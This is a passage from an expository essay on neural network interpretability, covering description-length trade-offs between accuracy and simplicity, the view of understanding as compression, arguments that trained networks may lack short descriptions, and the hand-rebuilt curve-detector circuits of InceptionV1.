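The formula is related to the minimum description length principle, a method for choosing between statistical models. The principle's two terms are the length of the model and the length of the data once the model is known. A lossy explanation gives only the rounded weights, but we could recover the noisy weights exactly by also sending corrections. If the sender and receiver both know that no weight is more than 0.03 from its rounded value, each correction is one of seven numbers and takes about 2.8 bits. The total is about 26 bits, still fewer than 48.

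Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply this principle to explanations, treating the network's function as the data and the explanation as the model. A network's function is known exactly, whereas with ordinary scientific data nobody knows how much of the misfit is noise. They therefore set a limit on the distortion and look for the least complex explanation within it, instead of adding the two terms together. In the example, a limit of 0.3 on the largest error selects the rounded weights. With a limit of 0.2, the error at (5, 5) rules them out, and only the original weights remain of the three candidates.

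Either way, somebody has to decide how much error is acceptable. Queloz and Beckmann weight the length of the model instead of the error, so a high weight in their formula corresponds to a low β. They suggest that a physicist looking for a unifying law might set the weight high and an ethnographer, who studies particular cultures, might set it low. For a network, the acceptable error should depend on what the explanation is for. Someone who needs to know whether the noisy network ever fires on a perfectly uniform patch cannot use the rounded weights, because they get that wrong.

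### What the choices of L, D and inputs commit one to

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The 9.5 bits don't include the bits needed to explain what a ReLU is or how the units connect, since those were agreed in advance. If "absolute difference" were a single word in the language, an even shorter description would be possible, but it would leave out P and Q and describe what the network computes without giving the steps.

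*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists three measures of simplicity that can rank explanations differently. The first is the number of entities in an explanation. The noisy and rounded networks would score the same on this measure, since both have two hidden units and six weights. The second is description length relative to a background theory. The third is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation, which no general procedure can calculate.

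Gauderis and colleagues divide the length of an explanation into two parts. The first is the length needed to describe the components and the wiring between them. Splitting a component into simpler pieces makes each piece shorter to describe but adds wiring, so past some point further splitting no longer shortens the total. The second is the length needed to relate the pieces to concepts the reader already has. A computer can reduce the first part automatically, but the second varies from person to person, and reducing one can increase the other. To keep the two aligned, Gauderis and colleagues propose a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people expect to find readable, such as sparse ones. This helps only to the extent that those expectations are right.

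The distortion measure determines which mistakes matter. Squared error penalises one large miss more than several small ones. For a classifier, we could instead count how often the explanation and the network give different labels. This measure ignores differences in the scores that don't change which label scores highest. Wolpert and colleagues distinguish between predicting a particular value and predicting a whole probability distribution. They recommend trying several measures, because each may reveal something different about the system.

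A more basic choice is whether D covers only the outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's, layer by layer. Gauderis and colleagues require an explanation to be detailed enough to rebuild what each component does, within the chosen tolerance. This excludes true but empty explanations, such as that a component is a mathematical function.

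Finally, D is an average over a set of inputs, so the result depends on which inputs are chosen. For dark-to-light edges like (2, 5), the squared error of the rounded description is 0.0049, so the original weights are worth their extra bits only if β is above roughly 7,900. For uniform patches like (5, 5), the threshold is about 600. Errors also grow with brightness, so a description that seems excellent on dim pictures may be poor on bright ones. At (200, 200), for example, the noisy network outputs 10 and the rounded one outputs 0.

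The inputs can also include interventions, which Gauderis and colleagues recommend if the explanation is supposed to be causally faithful. For example, the interchange intervention with (9, 4) as the source and (2, 5) as the base combines h₁ = 5.35 with h₂ = 2.93 in the noisy network to give 8.28, close to the algorithm's 8. The three-unit network from the previous section differs from the algorithm only after such a swap, so its D would be zero on ordinary inputs alone. Causal abstraction therefore fits into the formula as a choice of distortion measure and inputs.

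### Dropping parts and merging states

You can shorten a computation in two ways, which lead to the two levels of explanation. Jenner's *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* takes the terms for them from mathematics. A subset keeps some members of a collection and drops the others, while a quotient covers the whole collection but treats certain members as the same. A chapter of a book is a subset of its text, since it gives every word of one part and nothing about the rest. A summary is like a quotient because it covers the whole book without giving the exact wording.

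If we drop h₂ from the noisy network and keep the other weights as they are, we have a subset. It takes 24 bits and is exactly right whenever the left pixel is at least as bright as the right one. At (2, 5), however, it gives 0 when the network gives 2.93. This fits Jenner's observation that a detailed account of part of a network often explains its behaviour on part of the inputs. (He presents it as an intuition with exceptions, since a randomly chosen set of neurons might predict nothing at all.)

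A quotient merges states that play the same role. The inputs (5, 2), (6, 3) and (9, 6) give h₁ the values 3.19, 3.24 and 3.39. In the algorithm, all three values become P = 3, because the left pixel is brighter by 3. If brightness is a whole number from 0 to 9, rounding h₁ to the nearest whole number merges these states and gives the correct P for all 100 possible inputs. Rounding h₂ gives Q in the same way. Under interchange interventions, the rounded output equals P + Q for all 10,000 combinations of source and base.

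The weights are still irregular, but the irregularities only move the network between states that the algorithm treats as the same. With brighter pixels, they start to cause errors. At (11, 11) the output is 0.55, which rounds to 1 although the difference is zero. Jenner calls an abstraction with such exceptions "leaky" and expects most abstractions to be leaky in practice.

Dropping parts of the network gives a circuit. Merging states gives the variables of an algorithm, and the merging rule is the mapping from states to variables. Méloux and colleagues combine both kinds of shortening in the pair (S, τ). Dropping h₂ and rounding the three remaining weights gives max(0, x₁ − x₂), which takes less than 5 bits and describes the half of the network that responds when the left pixel is brighter.

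Merging can apply to neurons as well as to their values. *ILLC* (2025) describes a method that groups the neurons in each layer into clusters and replaces each cluster with a single node. The method measures output error separately from error in the merged activations, which shows whether a compressed network with good outputs still resembles the original inside. It also measures how many nodes a person would need to look at, and this number rises steeply as more clusters are kept.

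Jenner regards the detailed study of InceptionV1's early layers as mostly a subset explanation, although grouping the neurons by function is a step towards a quotient. The general statement that early layers detect simple shapes and later ones combine them is a quotient. Looking closely at some neurons tests this statement, which in turn helps researchers choose which neurons to study. The two kinds of explanation coincide if the subset grows to include the whole network and the quotient becomes very fine-grained, as nearly happens in the small networks that learn modular addition.

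A commenter on Jenner's post would match small parts of a network and high-level descriptions to inputs the other way round. In the commenter's view, a small part is a filter that can be applied to many kinds of input, while a high-level description holds only within a limited domain. The noisy network partly supports this, since the rounded description holds for all the dim pictures but fails on the bright ones. The correspondence between parts of a network and parts of its behaviour is therefore looser than the one between dropping and circuits or between merging and variables.

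### Understanding as compression

This view rests on the philosophical idea that understanding something means being able to get a lot of information from a little. Queloz and Beckmann find earlier versions of this idea among philosophers of science who held that good explanations unify many phenomena under few assumptions. They credit Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) with bringing information theory explicitly into the philosophy of understanding. According to Wilkenfeld, a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that they have a compact representation of it and a process for generating useful information from that representation.

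*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) derives two measures from this account. One person understands more than another if they can generate more from the same amount of memorised information, or the same amount from less. Memorising the noisy network's output, to the nearest whole number, for each of the 100 pairs of brightnesses from 0 to 9 would take about 330 bits. Somebody who can already subtract could give the same answers by memorising the rounded weights, which takes 9.5 bits.

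Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply Wilkenfeld's idea to interpretability. They argue that we understand a series of observations if we have an explanation that lets us reproduce the series or predict how it will continue. For an idealised pendulum, one can keep an equation and the starting conditions instead of recording its position at every moment. They equate structure with compressibility, so a purely random series has no structure and nobody can understand it. A network does well on new inputs because it has learned some of the structure in its training data, and a good explanation should show what it has learned.

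Not everyone equates understanding with compression. Queloz and Beckmann think that understanding a subject is having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. The model makes prediction possible, which in turn makes compression possible, so compression is the "shadow" of understanding. *Compressing Graphs* also combines the two ideas, proposing that the content of understanding has the form of a compressible graph.

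Interpretability needs only a low value of L(E) + β · D(E, N) if understanding is compression. But if compression is only a by-product of understanding, a low value is good evidence that somebody has understood the network, though it may be possible to get one without understanding it.

Queloz and Beckmann also give a reason to want short explanations, and it doesn't depend on this dispute. People have to remember what they understand, use it in their heads, show others that they understand it, and teach it, all of which is easier with a few clear principles. A network trained only to predict well doesn't have to do these things, which may be why its way of solving a task is so hard to understand.

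### The objection from zip files

A zip program compresses a file without helping anyone understand its contents. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise this point and answer that explanations are the kind of compression that helps people understand. That is surely true, but it uses understanding to decide which compressions count, when the view was supposed to explain understanding in terms of compression.

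Queloz and Beckmann give a more informative reply. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler reduced his records to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened them by abbreviating the most frequent words and symbols. Both would have found real patterns, but the stenographer's would be patterns in the notation, which don't help predict where Venus will be next month. A zip program likewise exploits repeated strings and frequent symbols, so it captures some structure, but of the notation rather than of what the notation describes.

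The discussion of locally decodable codes starts with a version of the objection about networks. Zip may shrink a file of weights more than any interpretability method can, but nobody would call the result an interpretation. The opening post suggests that understanding requires "local decodability", the ability to answer a question about one part of the original by reading only a small part of the compressed version. A commenter objects that it would be fairly easy to give zip's method this property without making it any more enlightening. Another asks why the parts of an explanation should correspond to the parts of the original file at all.

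One guess in the same discussion is that the savings come from the standard format for storing numbers, which wastes space on values that follow a bell curve, as trained weights tend to. If so, the compression would have nothing to do with what the network learned, and a file of random numbers drawn from a bell curve should shrink about as much as a file of trained weights. This would be easy to check.

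Zipping a network does not shorten its computation, because finding out how the network would label a photograph still requires unzipping the file and carrying out every multiplication. The objection therefore has much more force against the view that understanding a network means compressing its weights than against the view that it means compressing its computation.

A harder case is a small network trained to imitate a large one. It is a shorter computation, and its outputs may be very close to the original's. If D compares only outputs, the small network counts as an excellent explanation, even though it may work quite differently inside and be just as unreadable. Measuring distortion on the intermediate steps addresses the difference in how the networks work, but not the unreadability. As another comment in the discussion points out, if you scramble the symbols of the shortest possible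 description of something, it still contains the same information in the same number of bits, but nobody can read it until they know how to unscramble it.

So we have to measure L in an agreed language that people can already use. The compression view then survives the objection, but a good part of what makes an explanation understandable now depends on the choice of language rather than the number of bits.

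### Descriptions that are short but slow to run

A description can also be very short but take far too long to use. One participant in the discussion gives the example of a physical system governed by a compact equation. The equation determines everything the system will do, but predicting this may require calculating the whole path step by step. Similarly, a network's architecture, training data and training procedure determine how it will behave, but working out the behaviour from them takes an enormous amount of work.

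Suppose the training images count as background knowledge. A program that repeats the training exactly, including the same random choices, and then runs the resulting network would be quite short. It would also reproduce every activation, so its distortion would be zero by any measure. Few explanations of the network could score better under the formula, even though the program explains nothing about how the network labels a photograph.

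Ordinary networks have a milder form of the problem. Because a convolutional layer reuses its weights at every position, it can perform hundreds of times as many multiplications as it has weights, and anyone following the calculation has to track every multiplication.

One solution is to charge for running the explanation as well as for writing it down. Wolpert and colleagues do this in their general theory. They add up the inaccuracy of the predictions, the cost of computing them from the compressed state, and the cost of obtaining that state in the first place. Applied to networks, this suggests a third term:

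L(E) + β · D(E, N) + γ · T(E)

T(E) is the work it takes to get an answer from the explanation, and γ sets how heavily that work counts against it. The program that repeats the training now scores badly. Even if we ignore the training itself, the program must carry out every multiplication in the original network for each new photograph. The rounded pixel network scores well because it replaces multiplications with a subtraction. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) includes this work in the length itself. It measures the length of a proof about a network by how much work it takes to run the computation that establishes it.

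The extra term also helps with a case that Queloz and Beckmann take from logic. All the usual connectives, such as "and", "or" and "if … then", can be defined from a single one that means "not both". This makes the vocabulary as small as possible, but it makes ordinary reasoning very cumbersome. If ↑ means "not both", then "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). Queloz and Beckmann call this a false economy for everyday reasoning, although logicians do learn something about logic from the discovery that one connective is enough.

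Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the usual measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so are a poor model of human readers. They point to a recent proposal for measuring the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. This reply is sound in principle, but someone must now also choose how much weight the trade-off gives to computing effort, and a step that is easy for a computer may be very hard for a person.

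## The view that trained networks have no short description to find

We can rank explanations by how they trade off length against error, but there may be none that is both short and accurate. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that such an explanation exists for networks that do something difficult. They are mainly concerned with the brain, and treat artificial networks as the easier case.

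Lillicrap and Kording begin by noting that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students who take a course on the subject come to understand that code. But training then produces millions of weights, and neither of them knows anyone who feels they understand how those weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

Queloz and Beckmann report that more and more computer scientists believe that to understand is to compress. Lillicrap and Kording agree at least that people have so far needed a compact description to understand anything in a meaningful way. They differ from the optimists in expecting that trained networks may not have one, rather than in their view of what understanding is.

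### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. Counting only reasonably likely games, with 800 moves and 100 options per move, there are 10¹⁶⁰⁰ of them, and a piece of knowledge that rules out half still leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹.

Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the rules of good Go play are "heavy tailed", meaning that whichever few rules a player has learned, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better. They suspect this because people have long tried to distil Go into instructional books, mostly without success. In a made-up example without a heavy tail, each new rule removes half of the remaining mistakes, so ten rules leave only 0.1% of them. In a made-up example with a heavy tail, there are a million rules, with the second worth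 half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The best hundred rules then provide 36% of the total benefit, and the best thousand provide 52%.

The number of possible games is weaker evidence. In Nim, where players take objects from heaps, one short rule about binary digits gives perfect play however large the heaps are. Perfect play in Go also has a short description, which is the rules of the game plus an instruction to search every possible continuation, but it is far too slow to run. So the Go example supports a claim about descriptions that people can use, not about length alone.

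The difficulty with object recognition is the amount of information it requires. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so people have to learn them from the world. The same is true of the roughly 30,000 categories of objects that people can recognise. A network that performs as well as a person must store a great deal of such knowledge, and Lillicrap and Kording see no reason why that knowledge should compress well.

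They also cite attempts to shrink real networks. As of 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not read the compressed versions. This is their most direct evidence, but it mainly shows what certain methods could do at the time. Those methods were designed to produce smaller networks, and nothing in them favored readable ones.

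### Studying learning instead

Lillicrap and Kording conclude that researchers should divide a network's description into principles and data. The principles are its architecture, the rule that adjusts its weights, and the loss function, which scores its errors during training. These fit into a few equations. The data can't be usefully communicated, because nobody could absorb a million photographs from a description. Lillicrap and Kording recommend the same division for neuroscience, which they think should ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

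Lillicrap and Kording also reject the comparison of the brain to a gas, which Marr used to argue for higher levels of description. Atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They accept that a lossy model could be useful for something like eye movements, but deny that a compact model could perform the brain's more complicated tasks.

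*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a theory is now emerging. But a theory of training does not explain what a particular network has learned, which also depends on the data. If somebody swapped the labels "beagle" and "cat" in the training set, the same code would produce a network that calls beagles cats. Lillicrap and Kording defend the code on practical grounds, arguing that someone who knows how a network learned can change the code and build other networks, whereas the weights alone are of little use beyond the task they already perform.

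### Why most programs have no succinct algorithm

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, gives a mathematical version of the pessimistic view. He defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose edges carry the names of operations. A program implements the algorithm if we can obtain the program by replacing each name with code that performs the operation. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly takes the remainder of a division. A program implements this method whether it finds the remainder by repeated subtraction or in some other way.

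To rule out the trivial algorithm that just lists a network's weight matrices, Seiller adds a condition on size. Choose a function f that grows more slowly than its input, meaning that f(n)/n approaches zero as n grows. A program P admits an f-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm A with

size(A) ≤ f(size(P))

If f(n) = √n, the algorithm for a million-bit program can be at most 1,000 bits long. The function f(n) = n/10 doesn't qualify, because the algorithm could stay a tenth of the program's size however large the program grew.

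Seiller states that the proportion of programs of size n with an f-succinct algorithm tends to zero as n grows. He refers to standard counting arguments for the proof, which runs as follows:

1. There are 2ʲ strings of j bits, so the number of descriptions with at most k bits is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1.
2. Fix a procedure that turns descriptions into programs. Each description gives at most one program, so at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 programs have a description of k bits or fewer.
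3. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. If each is a program, the proportion with a description of k bits or fewer is less than 2ᵏ⁺¹/2ⁿ.
4. Set k to f(n). Since f(n) becomes negligible compared with n, the gap between them grows without limit and the proportion goes to zero.

The noisy pixel network has 48 bits of weights, so there are 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, ways to set them. Only 2²⁵ − 1 descriptions are at most half that long (24 bits), so fewer than one setting in eight million can have one. Fewer than one in 500 can have a description even ten bits shorter than the weights. Seiller infers that we shouldn't expect a generic setting of a network's parameters to have a succinct algorithm. He leaves open whether trained networks have one.

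The second step is questionable because it assumes that a description determines the program exactly, which an algorithm usually doesn't. The plain and rescaled pixel networks, for example, run the same algorithm with different weights. If the procedure isn't fixed, the result fails for Seiller's simplest kind of algorithm, in which the names of operations have no set meaning. Every program then implements the algorithm given by a graph with a single edge, because we can replace its one operation with the entire program. Seiller does assume a fixed procedure when he interprets succinctness in terms of shortest descriptions.

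So the counting argument limits how short an explanation can be if it specifies the exact weights. An explanation that leaves some details of the weights unspecified can be shorter, but it must still be informative, and the bits in its mapping count towards its length.

### Trained networks are not typical programs

The counting argument also gives every setting of the weights equal importance. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, 2023) show that even random weights don't produce typical functions. They studied small networks that take seven bits as input and output one bit. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸). They drew random weights 100 million times, recorded the function each network computed, and estimated its complexity by how well its list of 128 outputs compressed.

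The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, but when Mingard and colleagues picked weights at random, the chance of getting any particular function of that complexity fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The two effects nearly cancelled, so the networks produced simple functions about as often as complex ones. If they had picked functions at random instead, almost all of them would have been complex. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) attributes this bias to the simplicity of the procedure that turns weights into a function, since simple procedures tend to favour simple results.

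Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks did well if the target function was simple, whereas choosing at random among all functions that fit the training data worked no better than guessing. Networks that started with much larger random weights had a weaker bias toward simple functions and did worse on simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets.

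These results show that typical weights needn't produce typical functions, but they don't refute Lillicrap and Kording's view that the tasks themselves are complex. They also cover only which output the network gives for each input, and a network can compute a simple function with a very untidy circuit.

*Deep learning as program synthesis*, a 2026 essay, offers a bolder hypothesis about the inside of the network, that training searches for simple programs that explain the data. A program here is a combination of small operations that each take only a few inputs. One commenter objected that a network is already a program, and that all networks of one design have the same length. The essay's author replied that between the weights and the function there is an "effective program", which can be much smaller than the number of weights suggests. For example, a unit that never fires adds weights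 to the network without adding steps to the effective program.

The essay's clearest evidence comes from small networks that learn to add two numbers modulo 113. A network trains on perhaps 30% of the possible pairs and soon memorises them, but does no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the rest rises to nearly 100% within a few thousand steps. Around the same time, the weights come to place the numbers on a circle, so the network can add them as angles. Storing the answers to all 12,769 pairs would take about 87,000 bits, while describing the method based on angles takes far fewer. The essay's main example from a realistic network is the circuits in InceptionV1.

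The essay also describes an experiment in which researchers trained the same image classifier on correct labels and then on random ones. It fitted both sets almost perfectly, but it performed well on new pictures only after training on the correct labels. The essay's interpretation is that training finds a simple program if one exists. The experiment also supports Lillicrap and Kording. If there are 50,000 pictures in ten categories, reproducing random labels requires about 166,000 bits, so the network trained on them has no short description that gives the same answers. Whether a trained network is compressible therefore depends on the task, and classifying photographs of real objects presumably lies between addition and random labels.

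The author acknowledges several gaps in the essay's argument. Clean results like the one on addition are very rare, so they could be exceptions. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a program for continuous weights, because a network that runs one program can be changed gradually into a network that runs another, with no obvious boundary between them. It is also unclear how training could find short programs efficiently. A pseudorandom function has a short program, for example, but the author notes that training would essentially never find it from examples. A commenter recalled an experiment that combined several easy image questions into a single yes-or-no answer. Training stalled at around four questions, but worked with up to 20 if the network also received the answers to the individual questions. A task may therefore have a short solution that the network hasn't learned.

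### Explaining only part of a network, or accepting errors

Even if a whole network has no short exact description, an explanation may cover a single behaviour or contain some mistakes. Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any explanation significantly shorter than a network's shortest exact description must be wrong on at least one input. Anyone who accepts lossy explanations already expects some errors and will want to know how often they occur.

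For random functions with yes-or-no outputs, Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is too strong, because someone who stores three quarters of the table and guesses the rest will be wrong on only about an eighth of inputs. Rao's calculation does work for large tables if the explanation is less than about 18% as long as the table. So accepting errors allows moderate compression even of a random function, but not the drastic compression needed to make a large one readable.

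Rao also shows that an explanation for a limited region of inputs can be much simpler than one for all inputs, so both sides could be partly right. The facts about balloons are easy to state, and the way a network uses them to label one photograph may be easy to state too. But the collection of all such facts, for every category, may be too long for anyone to read, and Lillicrap and Kording's argument applies mainly to that collection.

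### What each side would have to show

People who think trained networks do have short descriptions can support their view with examples. Lillicrap and Kording would accept a language in which people could write code that directly builds a powerful network, without training it. Researchers have built curve detectors for InceptionV1 by hand, which passes this test for a small part of one network. To support a general claim, they would also have to succeed on parts they didn't choose for being readable, and report how long the explanation is and how often it fails.

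Showing that a trained network has no short description is harder than showing that it has one. Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for a proof that understanding such networks is impossible, but a counting argument can't provide one for a particular trained network, because it shows only that most programs are incompressible. More realistic evidence would be a heavy tail in a real network, where the error falls slowly as the explanation gets longer, whichever method researchers use to find it.

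A failed search is weak evidence by itself. In 2017 Kording and Eric Jonas tried common neuroscience methods on a microprocessor that ran old video games. The methods didn't reveal how the chip worked, although engineers had designed every part of it.

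## Can a vision circuit be rewritten by hand from its algorithm?

Unlike the microprocessor that Kording and Jonas studied, the curve detectors of InceptionV1 were not designed by anyone, so the OpenAI researchers had no design to compare their explanation with. Instead, they worked out an algorithm from the trained weights, set the weights of an empty network by hand to run it, and checked whether the new detectors behaved like the old ones.

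### What the curve detectors respond to

The circuit ends in the family of curve detectors from the background section, ten neurons in the network's fifth layer. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes their behaviour in detail, mostly for neuron 3b:379. A rewritten circuit has to reproduce that behaviour.

On ImageNet images, 3b:379 fires only 11% of the time. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into four groups: curves of roughly the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off that orientation, and images with no curve. The groups matched different ranges of activation quite cleanly. But strong activations are very rare, and many of the weak ones came from images Cammarata had not classed as curves. When each image is weighted by its activation, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the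 neuron's output.

The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. To see what had made the neuron fire, they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by its weight and turned the result into a picture. Many of the images without a curve label contained faint curves. Some of the remaining 45% should therefore be counted as curves, but it is unclear how much.

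Drawings allow a more systematic test, because the researchers can choose the orientation and radius of every curve. The best drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the neuron responded to curves with a wide range of radii. It also responded partially to straight edges, which are like curves with an infinite radius. Given a corner made of two straight lines, the neuron fired if either line ran along the curve it detects, and it fired more strongly as the researchers rounded off the corner. Barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

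### From edges to curves, layer by layer

The first two layers contain Gabor filters, each of which responds to a light stripe next to a dark one at a particular angle. They detect edges like the three-pixel edge detector from the background section, but in two dimensions and at many angles.

Some neurons in the third layer detect lines. Olah (2023) shows in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* how the network assembles these line detectors from detectors of colour contrast. The third layer also has two crude kinds of curve detector. One responds to several curves nested inside each other, which may help to explain why later detectors respond to curves of so many radii. The other responds to a line with shorter lines sticking out of it, like the teeth of a comb.

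By the fourth layer, some neurons look much like the final curve detectors, but they also fire weakly for a curve turned by 180 degrees. *Curve Detectors* calls this weak response an echo. The ten neurons in the fifth layer have no echoes.

These ten neurons get most of their input from the curve and line detectors in the fourth layer. An early curve detector excites a later one of similar orientation at every point along the arc. Olah and colleagues add that early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later neuron all along the arc. If the two orientations are close but not equal, the positive weights are often larger at one end of the arc. This makes sense geometrically, because a curve changes direction along its length, so a slightly tilted detector fits one end better than the other.

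The inhibition would be enough to remove the echoes. Suppose each early detector gives 1 for a curve in its own orientation and 0.2 for the opposite one (these numbers are made up). A later neuron takes the activation of the early detector that shares its orientation and subtracts the activation of the opposite detector. For a curve in its own orientation, it gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. For the opposite curve, it gets 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, which the ReLU turns into zero.

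Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in three other convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a similar progression from lines to curves in a vision transformer, which has a very different design.

### One rule for many weights

The weights leading to one curve detector are approximately a rotated copy of the weights leading to another. Olah and colleagues call a circuit with this property equivariant. Write W for the weight from an early detector of orientation φ to a later detector of orientation θ, at a relative position p. The property is then

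W(θ, φ, p) = G(φ − θ, p rotated by −θ)

G is a single template that depends only on the angle between the two detectors and on where p lies along the arc once the arc is rotated to a standard position. The template is also easy to describe in words. It is positive along the arc if φ − θ is close to zero, negative along the arc if φ − θ is close to 180 degrees, and small otherwise.

If there were ten early detectors and ten later ones, with a 5-by-5 grid of weights between each pair, the circuit would have 10 × 10 × 25 = 2,500 weights. The template needs only the 250 that lead to one later detector, and the verbal rule replaces most of those. This saving is possible because a curve can appear at any angle in a picture, and it is the kind of saving an explanation should make on the compression view.

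The rule cannot be exact. Turning a square grid by 90 degrees moves every point onto another point, but turning it by 36 degrees leaves most points between grid points, so the weights there have to be some kind of average. The ten detectors are also unevenly spaced, with two large gaps and some smaller ones in the orientations they cover.

Another family of neurons in InceptionV1 shares this symmetry with the curve detectors. Each responds to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse or blurred one on the other, which often happens at the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. These neurons surprised the researchers and confused them at first. Olah shows that the neurons combine detectors of fine patterns with detectors of coarse ones, and that the weights rotate along with the feature.

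### The algorithm, the circuit and the mapping

Leaving out the neurons and weights, the procedure for finding a curve of orientation θ at a given position is:

1. Measure how strongly brightness or colour changes across short edges at every angle.
2. Combine edges that continue one another into lines, and edges that gradually turn into short curves.
3. Follow an arc of orientation θ. At each point, add the evidence for lines and short curves that run along the arc, and subtract the evidence for short curves of the opposite orientation.
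4. If the total is positive, report it as the evidence for a curve. Otherwise, report zero.

The circuit is the part of InceptionV1 that runs from the pixels through the edge, line and early curve detectors to the ten neurons, including the weights between them. The mapping connects the two:

| Variable in the algorithm | Neurons in InceptionV1 | Its value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge at a position and angle | Gabor filters in layers 1 and 2 | Activation at that position |
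| Line at a position and angle | Line detectors in layers 3 and 4 | Activation at that position |
| Short curve at a position and orientation | Early curve detectors in layers 3 and 4 | Activation, ignoring weak echoes |
| Curve at a position and orientation | Ten curve detectors in layer 5 | Which neurons fire, and how strongly |

The last row is less straightforward. A single neuron may respond equally to a faint curve at exactly the right orientation and a clear curve that is slightly off. To tell these apart, we have to compare the neuron with its neighbours, since a curve halfway between two detectors' orientations should activate both. The value of "orientation" is therefore a property of the whole family of neurons.

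### Setting the weights by hand

To test the explanation, the researchers made a clean-room reimplementation, which means rebuilding a program from a description of how it works without copying any of its code. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* describes a small Python program that, without any training, filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending in curve detectors.

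*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares these artificial neurons with the natural ones by showing both the same drawn curves. Over a range of radii and orientations, their responses are close but not identical. Olah and colleagues similarly write that the hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the originals.

Rabiza treats the study as a representative case of mechanistic explanation. Following the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen, he says that scientists take a mechanism apart, find out what each part does, and may then put the parts back together in a working model, a step he calls recomposition. Recomposition is a demanding test because a vague description isn't enough to set the weights. Someone who says only that the neurons "detect curves from lines" still has to decide which lines, where, and with what sign.

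The result shows that the algorithm is sufficient for a network to respond to curves much as InceptionV1 does. The network needs only the steps the researchers understood, and nothing else from the trained weights.

A hand-made curve detector that resembles the natural one doesn't rule out other computation in the trained circuit. The plain and three-unit pixel networks gave identical outputs for every pair of pixels but worked differently inside, and the same could be true of the two curve detectors. This is less likely here, because the researchers took the algorithm from the weights and didn't invent it to fit the outputs. But they report many smaller weights whose role they don't understand, and a program written from the explanation can't include those.

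Whether the small weights matter depends on how they add up. Suppose a neuron has five inputs with weights of 1 and 500 inputs with weights of 0.02, and every input equals 1. The large weights contribute 5. If the small ones are all positive, they contribute 10, and an explanation that ignores them misses most of the total. If their signs are random, they largely cancel and typically contribute about 0.45 in either direction.

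Drawn curves test only what the algorithm describes, so they can't reveal a second function that only fur or lettering would trigger. The evidence against a second function comes from photographs, where the curve labels covered 55% of the output. A close match over the range of radii and orientations also doesn't guarantee that the copy has the same weaknesses. Predicting how a tiny change to an image will affect the trained detector requires knowing how fragile the detector is, which the four steps don't cover.

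Even if the artificial neurons respond as the natural ones do, the later layers might not be able to use them. One could test this by replacing the natural neurons in InceptionV1 with the artificial ones and measuring how many photographs the network still labels correctly. This would test the whole family at once, whereas interchange interventions could test each variable separately.

### Dog heads facing left and right

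Olah and colleagues describe a second circuit with a different kind of algorithm. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs, including some that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately and joins the two cases at the end. It could have simply added up the evidence for eyes, fur and a snout, regardless of their arrangement.

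The circuit spans four layers. For three of them there are two mirrored pathways, one for each direction, and at each step they inhibit each other. Neurons that respond to either pathway then combine them. In a much simplified form, if l and r are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, the circuit computes

left = max(0, l − r), right = max(0, r − l), head = left + right

These are the equations of the plain pixel network, with dog heads in place of pixels. If l = 1 and r = 0, the circuit and a simple sum l + r both give 1. If l and r are both 1, the circuit gives 0 and the sum gives 2. So the two agree on ordinary pictures of one dog but differ when a picture mixes features from both sides. Olah and colleagues compare the circuit to the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two statements is true, but they claim only a partial resemblance because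 real inhibition needn't cancel everything.

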